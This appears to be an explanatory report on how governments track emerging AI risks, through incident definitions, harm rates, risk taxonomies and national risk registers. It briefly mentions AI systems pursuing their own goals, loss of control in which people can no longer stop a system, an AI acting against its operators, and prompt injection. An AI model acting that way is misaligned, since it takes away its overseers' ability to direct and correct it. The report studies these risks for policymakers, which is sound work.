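# How governments monitor and measure emerging AI risks

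## What it means to track a risk that is not yet well understood

Governments monitor the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), as they do infectious disease and road accidents, so that they can see a harm growing and have a chance to limit it. The systems range from driverless cars to general-purpose AI models, which power chatbots and can do many tasks, such as writing text, producing images and programming computers. Criminals already use these models for fraud, blackmail and making sexual images of people without their consent. The evidence for other risks, such as AI helping a novice make a biological weapon, comes mainly from tests of what the models can do.

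Officials who track AI harms often have neither an agreed definition of the harm nor a rough count of the people it could affect. When a doctor reports a case of measles, by contrast, the disease has an agreed definition, and the health ministry knows roughly how many people live in the district.

### Risk, hazard, incident and near miss

A risk combines how likely an event is with how bad its consequences would be. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a body of mostly wealthy countries that drafts shared standards. Its paper *Name it to tame it* gives the example of an explosion at a chemical plant, which is a greater risk in a densely populated area because the consequences would be worse.

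The simplest way to combine a risk's likelihood and severity is to multiply them. A 1% chance each year of an accident that costs $100 million gives an expected loss of $1 million a year, the same as a certain loss of $1 million every year. The certain loss appears in the records in the first year, but the accident has about a 90% chance of not happening at all in ten years, so a decade without one is weak evidence that the risk is small. This matters for AI because some of the risks that most concern governments would be rare and severe.

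The OECD has also tried to fix the vocabulary for harm that has happened and harm that might. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew on a survey of more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws. They define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm of one of four kinds:

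- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" any of these harms. A near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, counts as a hazard under this scheme.

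Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool that misreads one type of scan. The flaw is a hazard from the day the hospital installs the tool. A wrong reading is a near miss if a doctor catches it before treatment starts, and an incident if it leads to the wrong treatment and harms the patient.

The OECD's definitions are deliberately broad. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, misuse counts as well as malfunction, and a series of small incidents can add up to a serious one. Laws that require companies to report incidents use narrower definitions. The OECD gives no threshold for "plausibly" in its definition of a hazard, so two careful officials could look at the same flaw and one would record a hazard while the other would record nothing. This makes hazards much harder to count than injuries.

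### Exposure and the harm rate

A count of incidents means little without some idea of how often harm could have occurred. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur. Exposure might be measured in users, conversations or miles driven, depending on the harm. Dividing the amount of harm by the exposure gives the harm rate.

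Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in several American cities, are the clearest case of an AI system whose harm rate outsiders can work out. Through June 2026 they drove 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports that they were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, or about 182 in total. Human drivers in the same areas have 3.77 per million miles, which would come to about 1,023 over the same distance. Waymo advertises this difference as an 82% reduction.

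The human crash rate took more work to calculate than Waymo's. Analysts started with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the places where Waymo operates. They counted only passenger vehicles, excluded freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drive most. They then raised the result because, by a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that correction, the human rate would be roughly 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage about 74%. Waymo has an advantage either way, but even here one assumption about unreported crashes changes its size by several percentage points.

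The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reported in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. IIHS did the analysis independently, but it relied on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Federal rules require operators to report crashes but not miles. The IIHS data also included 50 crashes involving cars from Cruise, a former competitor, that were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police. The researchers could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because they had no usable mileage from the company.

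Even a good harm rate can miss risks. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so an average over hundreds of millions of past miles may not describe the cars now on the road, as the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer pointed out to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The human benchmark also excludes freeways. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo stressed that nobody was hurt and nothing collided. In the OECD's terms these were near misses, which don't add to an injury rate, so a regulator that watched only the harm rate would have had no reason to act. The department called the freeway operation an "imminent hazard", and it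 had grounds to, because corrective measures taken after similar events in May had failed to stop them.

### What an emerging risk lacks

A risk is emerging when nobody can yet estimate from past cases how often it causes harm, how bad the harm is and what causes it. Road crashes are an established risk because analysts can make these estimates. Driverless cars are new, but the means of measuring their crashes already existed, since police crash forms graded injuries and states estimated how far people drove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, uses the term a little differently, for risks that arise at the frontier of what general-purpose AI can do. The two senses overlap heavily, since new capabilities have short histories.

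Most AI harms lack agreed categories, a count of cases, a measure of exposure and a known causal path, all of which Waymo's analysts could take for granted.

The same AI incident can fall into different categories in different countries, even under the OECD's definitions. Perset and Aranda note that some countries treat elections as critical infrastructure and others do not. A faked recording that disrupts a vote would therefore count as harm to infrastructure in the first group and harm to communities in the second. They also let each jurisdiction decide what makes an incident serious. This flexibility helps countries agree on the text, but it means that nobody can safely add their national figures together.

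Counts of AI incidents come mostly from the news. The OECD's *AI Incidents* describes a monitor that gathers press reports from around the world, but says these probably cover only a small subset of actual incidents. Mengesha and colleagues add that news sources favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow and diffuse harms. Bengio and colleagues find many documented cases of fraud, blackmail and intimate images involving AI, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

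California requires companies that test autonomous cars there to report every collision to the state, which offers a rare chance to check how well news coverage tracks actual incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with a news-based incident database and found almost no relationship between the two from month to month (a correlation of 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match). This is one technology in one state, and the database held at most four cases a month, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Still, if press coverage is a poor guide to crashes that reporters follow closely, there is little reason to trust it for harms that happen in private. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) sensibly suggests using press coverage as an early sign of which issues need attention,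 not as a measure of harm.

Exposure is often the hardest gap to fill. Mengesha and colleagues write that data on deployment and use does not exist, or is not public, for most types of AI harm. A company that runs a chatbot can count its conversations, and a government could require it to share the number. Nobody has a comparable count for deepfakes, which are fabricated images, video or audio of real people. Anonymous users copied the software for making them thousands of times, and Abraham and colleagues had to estimate its spread from the "stars" programmers gave it on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Stars measure programmers' interest in the software, not the number of fakes in circulation.

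A rising count of reported cases is almost impossible to interpret without knowing how much people use the systems involved. If reported cases double while use triples, the average use has become safer. If use stays flat but journalists start paying attention, the count can double with no change in the harm.

The cause of a harm can also be hard to establish. After a collision, investigators have damaged vehicles, sensor records and a well-understood sequence of events. The evidence is less clear when people, many of them teenagers, have died by suicide after confiding in chatbots, sometimes over thousands of messages. Families have sued, alleging that the products lacked adequate safeguards and made the victims' mental health worse. But people may also turn to chatbots because they are already in despair, and a transcript alone rarely shows whether the chatbot made it worse. The OECD's definition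 of an AI incident requires that an AI system "leads to" the harm, so counting such a death as an incident means taking a position on its cause. Causation is even harder to judge for harms that have never occurred, because the only evidence is a theory of how they would come about.

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Acting early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting for more evidence may leave people unprotected.

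### Monitoring as a standing task of the state

One response is to gather evidence faster. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone (then at the University of Cambridge) and Jack Clark (then at the AI company Anthropic) proposed that governments build a permanent capacity to measure AI systems and their effects. They observed that governments manage inflation, traffic and epidemics with regular statistics but learned about AI by convening experts, which they considered too slow and haphazard. They granted that an ad hoc meeting is sometimes the best method when little is known, but argued that without continuous monitoring a government will often fail to notice that there is anything to meet about.

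Whittlestone and Clark separate measurement from monitoring. Measurement means gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring means repeating the measurement over time to detect changes. They use facial analysis as an example. In 2018 the Gender Shades project showed that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM, one of the companies involved, updated its product. A year later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant disparities between demographic groups. Both audits tested products at a single moment, but companies keep changing their products, so Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously.

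They also suggested that governments keep a national record of concrete cases of harm, collect figures on AI adoption by sector, and track who controls the computing power, data and skilled people that AI development needs. Computing power could serve as an early warning because, for some systems, such as language models, it is closely related to what the finished system can do. They warned that the effort could fail if a measurement office produced figures no decision-maker had asked for, and recommended starting with small pilots tied to a specific policy need. They predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would release harmful products that officials lacked the tools to deal with, surprised legislators would pass hurried laws, and industry would fund measurement schemes that served its own interests.

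Whittlestone and Clark were optimistic because the AI sector already produces a great deal of usable data. This is true of research, where papers and test scores are public, but much less true of use and harm, the two quantities needed to calculate a harm rate. Their proposal also limited governments to what an ordinary customer could learn about a commercial product, with no privileged access to companies' intellectual property. The European Union and California have since gone further and now require some developers to report certain incidents. Three years after the proposal, *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) still found that civil society groups with limited capacity did most of the monitoring of AI in use. It called on governments to take the lead because tests before release cannot fully predict what happens afterwards.

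Each tool now available to governments supplies part of the missing information. Risk taxonomies give officials fixed categories for sorting risks or incidents. A national risk register lists the risks a government has decided to prepare for, each with an assessment and a responsible owner. Where there is no data on how often a harm occurs, officials can turn to expert estimates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, 272 specialists rated the probability and severity of 24 AI risks. Capability evaluations test what a model can do, to identify dangers before they cause harm. Public databases collect incidents from the news, reporting laws require companies to disclose some of them, and near-miss schemes record events that could have caused harm but did not. Analysts can then compare estimates of harm with estimates of use. Population statistics, such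 as those on employment or health, may reveal harms that never appear as separate events.

Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries assessed in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment covered countries' readiness to govern the most capable AI systems. It used only public information up to the end of August 2026, so it would not include reporting channels that governments keep confidential.

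## Risk taxonomies: deciding what to look for

Before officials can count AI harms, they have to decide what kinds of harm there are, and a risk taxonomy records that decision. If criminals clone a man's voice to empty his mother's bank account, one office might file the case under "fraud" and another under "deepfakes". Adding the two offices' totals would then count the case twice.

A fixed list of risks also lets researchers see which ones go unmentioned. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) checked public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies against a list of 24 AI risks. Among the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged that an AI system might pursue goals in conflict with human ones. Almost none of the 200 companies mentioned that AI could concentrate power among those who control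 it.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The 24 risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database maintained by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The specialists who rated risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the same list. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) describe how they built the database in *The AI Risk Repository*. They had noticed that people who write about AI use the same word for different risks and different words for the same risk. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. They decided to collect and reconcile the existing lists.

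The researchers found 17,288 articles through searches and consultations. They screened 7,945 of these using software that learns from reviewers' choices to put likely matches first, and stopped when further screening was unlikely to find anything relevant. They read 91 in full and kept 43. Experts later recommended more, which brought the total to 74 documents by December 2025. The researchers extracted 1,725 risks from these documents, staying as close as they could to the original wording.

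The AI Risk Repository built its categories by starting with a good existing taxonomy and revising it wherever a risk did not fit, until the categories were stable. For harms, it began with a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks that had six areas. That taxonomy had no good place for failures of the AI system itself, attacks on its security, or competition that pushes developers to release unsafe products. Adding these resulted in seven domains and 24 subdomains.

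| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| 2. Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
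| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; risks from several interacting AI agents |

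The domain taxonomy covers harms and hazards. A separate causal taxonomy sorts risks by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm (entity), whether the outcome is expected (intent), and whether it happens before or after deployment (timing). Each factor also has an "other" option. About 62% of the collected risks arise after deployment and 13% before it.

These percentages measure what authors write about, which may have little to do with how often anything happens. The Repository has no data on likelihood or severity, but it does show that the older lists had large gaps. On average they covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains, so an official who adopted one would typically have missed two thirds of the types of risk that other experts had identified. Only 7% of the lists included risks from interactions between AI agents.

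### Taxonomies of harms and taxonomies of causes

A patient who follows false medical advice from a chatbot may suffer the same injury whether the chatbot made a mistake or somebody tampered with it. Health ministries need to classify such cases by harm to count injuries, and engineers need to classify them by cause to prevent more.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, concentrated on harms. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) describes its framework, which they developed while labelling about 100 real incidents. The framework recognises an AI harm only if a person, place or thing experiences harm, or potential harm, directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. The link is direct if the harm would not have happened without the system, or if the system had behaved differently. In 2017 a driverless metro train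 in Delhi hit a wall because staff had failed to set its brakes after a maintenance check, so this was not an AI harm. A self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 did cause an AI harm, because its software struggled to recognise jaywalkers as pedestrians.

Hoffmann and Frase then divide harms into tangible and intangible ones. An outsider can observe and verify tangible harms, such as a broken arm or lost money. Intangible harms include psychological distress, discrimination and loss of privacy. The framework also separates harm that occurred from harm that could have occurred. If a driverless car runs a red light and hits somebody, that is a "harm event". If a pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss, and if the junction is empty, it is a "harm issue" with no imminent danger. The OECD would call the last two cases hazards.

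The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy classifies AI incidents by their technical causes. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents it as a tool for people who have only press reports to work from. It has three linked lists: what the system was for, how it was built, and what went wrong technically. The system's purpose, such as "translation", is nearly always clear from news stories. The annotator then infers the likely method and failure from expert knowledge and earlier incidents involving systems with the same purpose. The annotator marks every label as "known" or "potential".

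When Pittaras and McGregor applied this to their first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were only "potential". They assigned an average of 1.2 goals per incident but 3.8 technical failures, which suggests that annotators often could not choose between several possible explanations. Coders also found causes harder to classify than harms in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a later study of 1,331 incidents involving children. In a sample of 150, their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed.

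### The EU's short list

Nobody is legally required to use these taxonomies, but the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains a much shorter list that does have legal consequences. The Code is voluntary, but following it is a way to comply with binding obligations under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, according to a statement on ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu by the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models on the EU market.

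Companies that sign up to the chapter must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- loss of control over the AI;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- harmful manipulation.

CSET explains that the company must estimate the likelihood and severity of each of the four risks, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and keep adding safeguards until it is. The company must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

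Discrimination, fraud and job losses are in the MIT taxonomy but not among the EU's four risks, partly because the two lists have different purposes. The MIT list is meant to be complete, while the EU list tells particular companies what they must investigate before anything has gone wrong. A regulator can reasonably expect companies to assess four risks thoroughly. The same requirement for 24 would be much harder to enforce, and companies would be tempted to treat the assessment as a form to fill in.

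### One scam under several taxonomies

The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes a French woman who sent €830,000 to scammers who had used AI-generated images and deepfake videos to convince her that she was in a relationship with the actor Brad Pitt. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 901*, the woman, known publicly as Anne, thought Pitt needed the money for kidney treatment, and she also divorced her husband. After French television broadcast her story in January 2025, people mocked her online so heavily that the channel withdrew the programme.

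Software assigned the MIT and OECD labels in the table below, and both sets appear in public databases. The other labels follow from each framework's definitions. CSET had stopped labelling incidents by then.

| Taxonomy | Label for the scam |
|---|---|
| MIT causal taxonomy | Human; intentional; after deployment |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Malicious actors and misuse: fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
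| OECD monitor | Economic, psychological, reputational, and human or fundamental rights harm |
| CSET framework | Tangible harm event: financial loss |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Goal: image and video generation; method uncertain; no evident technical failure |
| EU Code of Practice | Not a systemic risk in itself; closest to harmful manipulation |

An official counting the people AI had harmed psychologically would find Anne's case in the OECD data but not under the single MIT domain label. The case would also be missing from CSET's labels for the AI Incident Database, because Hoffmann and Frase chose to record only three kinds of intangible harm there, none of which is distress.

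It is also unclear whether the scam passes CSET's test of a direct link. Romance fraud is much older than deepfakes, and nearly 70,000 people reported it to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2022, according to one news report collected in the database. The scam fails the test if Anne would have sent the money after seeing crudely edited photographs, and nobody can know whether she would have. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy has a different problem, because the software did what its users wanted. A list of technical failures can record little about deliberate misuse, and the MIT AI Risk Repository classes about half of all reported incidents as intentional.

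The databases even differ in what they include in the incident. The AI Incident Database groups Anne's case with that of a British man who lost £200 to a fake Jennifer Aniston. The OECD's *AI Deepfakes Fuel Sophisticated Online Scams in France* (2025) combines it with fake appeals for victims of the Los Angeles fires. Counting entries in either database would therefore give the wrong number of victims.

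### How categories fail

Some categories overlap. Slattery and colleagues note that AI-generated disinformation fits under both misinformation and malicious misuse, so their coders had to choose whichever seemed more relevant. Other categories are too broad. The subdomain for fraud and scams also includes plagiarism and the creation of humiliating or sexual images. Its share of reported incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository. That increase could come from investment scams, sexual deepfakes of schoolgirls or both, and a government would need different policies for each.

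*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) avoids overlapping categories by describing each risk along seven dimensions, including whether it is intentional, whether it involves one agent or several, and whether it affects outsiders. This describes each risk in more detail but makes risks harder to count, since two risks can match on five dimensions and differ on the other two.

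People who use the same categories often disagree about where an incident belongs. Researchers usually measure agreement with a kappa score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified ten incidents. Their kappa was 0.31 for the severity of the harm and 0.56 for the AI Act's risk levels, which run from minimal to unacceptable. Ten incidents is a very small sample, but Mengesha and colleagues found similar agreement on a simpler task. They asked people whether incidents matched a specific monitoring question, and the average scores were 0.56 for injuries involving autonomous vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots.

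Scores can be higher when the coders helped to write the categories. Three developers of a taxonomy of AI security incidents, described in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), scored between 0.65 and 0.78 on five incidents. This is weak evidence of how officials who had never seen the taxonomy would score. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether outsiders can apply their categories consistently.

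Language models can label thousands of reports, and the MIT tracker relies on them. In the June 2026 pilot, four of the eight models tested did worse than chance on the AI Act's risk levels. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human level of agreement on all five taxonomies. However, they tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to write them, so the result may not hold for other cases. Models do better with broad categories. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), GPT-4o sorted harms from news reports into the seven MIT domains with a score of 0.90 out of 1 against human labels. But seven domains are often too broad to help a ministry decide what to do.

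New technology creates cases that don't fit existing categories. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that a taxonomy of AI methods written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". In the MIT causal taxonomy, 21% of risks are already classed as "other" for who or what caused them. Some of these risks are vaguely described, but others are caused by humans and AI systems together. Such joint causes are likely to become more common as people delegate longer tasks to AI agents.

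An existing taxonomy can leave out much of what real cases involve. A related study, *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), classified responses to AI incidents rather than the risks themselves. About 40% of the 23,994 labels it assigned were in subcategories that the earlier taxonomy lacked.

Adding categories solves this problem but makes old and new figures harder to compare. The MIT taxonomy now has 24 subdomains, while the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* still describes 23, and *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents from the news, uses 25. The share of incidents that the MIT tracker puts in the AI Act's "high risk" level fell from 35% in an earlier version to 26% now. The database grew between the two versions, so the drop may reflect different incidents, different labelling or both.

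The tracker's severity scale has also expanded, from ten types of harm to 13. One of its charts ranks each incident by its highest score on any type. Adding types can raise that score but never lower it, so incidents could appear to be getting worse even if nothing about them had changed. The best remedy is to keep the original reports and reclassify all of them whenever the categories change. Language models make this practical, and the MIT team plans to do it, but relabelling cannot recover details that the original reports left out.

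Incident records do not cover every category in a risk taxonomy. OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation, publishes a list of the main risks in applications built on language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking of 20 such risks with recorded incidents, but could measure only 17 of the risks. For those 17, the experts and the incident data agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.20 and a margin of error that included zero. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, ranked first among the experts but twelfth in the incident data. The low count alone cannot show whether the experts overestimated the risk or victims rarely notice or report it.

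### Living with several taxonomies

Sidhu and colleagues argue that answering these problems with a single official taxonomy would confuse definitions with taxonomies. Conflicting legal definitions cause trouble because a company has to know whether it must report an event. Taxonomies can coexist because they serve different purposes, and the AI Incident Database hosts CSET's, the MIT one, and Goals, Methods and Failures. Anne's case supports the argument, since the MIT label helps a fraud agency, the OECD's four harms help a service for victims, and neither label is wrong.

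Several taxonomies can share a database only if people actually apply them, and labelling by hand takes a lot of work. CSET labelled nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped. A government that wants to follow a trend also has to keep using one taxonomy, however many others researchers use. Once a law attaches duties to a category, as the EU has done with its four systemic risks, companies and regulators need to agree on what the category covers.

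Governments have not agreed on one list of AI risks. Chin compares official documents from three jurisdictions. China's framework separates risks inherent in AI, such as flaws in models and data, from risks in its use, which it divides into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. American guidance on managing AI risk describes the characteristics of a trustworthy system instead of prescribing types of risk. The EU applies its four systemic risks to the most advanced models, and the AI Act separately sorts AI systems by level of risk. These schemes categorize different things, so one jurisdiction's categories cannot easily be converted into another's.

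The OECD has tried to standardise the questions in an incident report rather than impose a single set of risks. Its common reporting framework started with 88 possible criteria, which officials and experts helped cut to 29. Only seven are mandatory, including a description of the incident, the type and severity of harm, and the connection between the AI system and what happened. Countries that collect these details can still sort cases into their own categories.

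## National risk registers and foresight

A taxonomy classifies AI risks but doesn't establish how much a government should prepare for each one. Several governments use a national risk register to decide this for risks of all kinds. The United Kingdom has published one since 2008 and explains its method in detail, so the British case shows how a register works and why AI is hard to fit into one.

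The UK government's published *National Risk Register* is an edited copy of the classified National Security Risk Assessment, which ministries and local emergency planners use. Since the 2023 edition, the two have shared a structure and a method, and officials have left out only what they consider too sensitive.

### How the UK scores a risk

Officials first ask experts inside and outside government which events could seriously damage the whole country. Every risk on the resulting list has an owner, the department or agency that must assess how likely it is and how bad it would be.

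The owner works from a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event after officials exclude highly unlikely extremes. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the example of a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill. The scenario gives hospitals and power companies something definite to plan against, but it is not a forecast.

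The owner then estimates the chance that the scenario happens at least once within five years, or within two years for malicious acts, because those threats change faster. For a flood, the owner can use records and models. For a terrorist or cyber attack, analysts assess the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, then combine the three judgements into one percentage.

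Impact covers seven areas, including deaths and injuries, essential services, the economy, the environment and international relations. The owner scores each area and combines the results into a single impact score. Each risk therefore has two scores from 1 to 5, for likelihood and impact. The table shows the bands for likelihood and for two of the impact measures.

| Score | Likelihood of the scenario | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
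|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Finally, experts from industry, charities, universities and government challenge the scores, and officials attach a confidence rating to each.

The bands rise steeply so that planners can put a rail accident and a pandemic on the same chart. But the top impact band has no upper limit, so an event that killed 1,100 people and one that killed a million would both score 5. The scale therefore cannot distinguish the worst outcomes imagined for AI from much smaller disasters.

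The UK's 2026 register adds a scenario in which a sophisticated attack hits one or more data centres where many companies keep their servers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the attackers steal customer records and intellectual property, recovery takes days to weeks, and restoring the lost information could take years. The government puts the likelihood at 5–25% and the impact at "moderate", meaning up to 200 deaths and hundreds of millions of pounds in losses. New scenarios for cyber attacks on water companies and police systems have the same scores, probably because the government groups its most sensitive risks and publishes only their average, so readers cannot tell which of the three worries officials most.

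Scores can also change a great deal without any new event. The UK government's *National Risk Register* gave a failure of the water supply the lowest possible impact score in 2025 and the highest in 2026. The government attributes the change to further analysis, which found much greater effects on essential services than it had expected. Engineers have run water systems for well over a century, so scores for less familiar risks deserve at least as much caution.

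Officials choose a representative set of risks for the register and prepare for the consequences those risks share, using stockpiles and response teams that work whatever the cause. This approach gives a reasonable argument for leaving AI out, since a city that loses its water to an AI-assisted attack needs the same tankers as it would after a burst main. The argument is weaker for an AI system that acts against its operators, because the response would need people who can find and shut down every copy of the system, and flood plans don't provide them.

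### Where AI strains the method

The register covers acute risks, sudden events that need an emergency response. A flood starts on a particular day, and a department can estimate the chance of one. AI more often makes other events worse. FAS and FLI's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing for American policymakers from two non-profit organisations, describes AI as exacerbating existing risks such as cyber attacks, manipulated information and the spread of weapons. In a register, these effects should raise the scores of existing entries, because a separate entry for AI could count the same harm twice.

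The worst-case scenario is also harder to write for an emerging risk, because officials don't know which extremes are unlikely enough to discard. Two departments could therefore write and score very different scenarios for the same AI risk.

Scenarios for loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, could differ widely. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. Some require a system more intelligent than humans, and others only a sufficiently capable one. The definition in the International AI Safety Report implies that there is no clear way to regain control, while the one in the EU's Code of Practice allows that people might regain it.

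Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, and falls below the economic threshold that American officials have used to identify national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. A department asked to score "loss of control" would get very different answers depending on which degree it picked. Stix and colleagues did not estimate how likely any of the three is.

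Chin separates sudden from gradual loss of control, which in British terms would be acute and chronic risks respectively. For each risk, Chin traces a pathway step by step from the first hazard to the final harm. Pathways don't require probability estimates, and they show officials where they might intervene. They can also be misleading, because a chain of ten plausible steps may be very unlikely as a whole.

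Other AI risks fit the existing method quite well. In November 2026 Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that the country will likely face AI cyber attacks on its critical infrastructure by 2028, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. British intelligence analysts formally use "likely" to mean a 55–75% chance, which would be far inside the register's top band. However, Horne's warning covers attacks of any severity, while the register scores only a severe one. The centre also expects criminals and states to use AI mainly to scale up tactics they already have, so officials can keep their existing scenarios and revise the scores.

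Some evidence supports revising them upwards. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs at the end of November that the centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI, but a jump of that size would be surprising if nothing else had changed.

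### Two registers, one of them unpublished

AI first appeared in the UK's National Risk Register in August 2023, as a chronic risk. The government had recently removed chronic risks from the scored assessment, so AI had a short description but no scenario or scores. The description mentioned harmful misinformation, a loss of economic competitiveness, and AI's implications for both chronic and acute risks. Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that AI was "barely mentioned", as Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023) reported. He wanted a sub-committee of the National Security Council to track it.

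That autumn the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set up the Central AI Risk Function, a team of policymakers and AI experts who identify, assess and prepare for AI risks. The team maintains a separate AI Risk Register, which lists individual risks to national security, the economy and society.

The government promised to publish this register. In early 2024 an MP asked how many risks it contained. DSIT gave no number, but confirmed that publication would begin that spring. In December a member of the House of Lords asked whether the new government intended to go ahead with the register. DSIT replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the register had existed since 2023 and that ministers were considering "how best to engage the wider public". It did not repeat the promise to publish, and the government does not appear to have published the register since.

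In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss of control. The minister Dan Jarvis answered, in the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the AI Risk Register already included such scenarios. People outside government therefore know that the scenarios exist, but not what happens in them, how officials scored them or which department would have to respond.

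Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed scenario for an AI-assisted biological attack could help an attacker. But the National Risk Register includes terrorism and chemical weapons scenarios, which the government groups and averages to limit that danger. The UK Health Security Agency also publishes its own specialist assessment, the *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), which covers the likelihood and impact of selected health threats over the next five years. DSIT could presumably do something similar for AI. Publication would also let outside researchers challenge the scenarios.

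### Foresight in place of probabilities

In July 2025 the UK's Cabinet Office and Government Office for Science published the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 long-term risks, from climate change and antibiotic resistance to skills shortages and AI. It assesses all of them except end-to-end encryption, which the government was still reviewing.

The analysis contains no probabilities because, according to the government, chronic risks are systemic and enduring, which makes traditional probabilistic assessments less effective. Climate change and AI's effect on jobs are already happening, so it makes little sense to estimate the chance that they will happen in the next five years. The uncertainty is about how far they will go.

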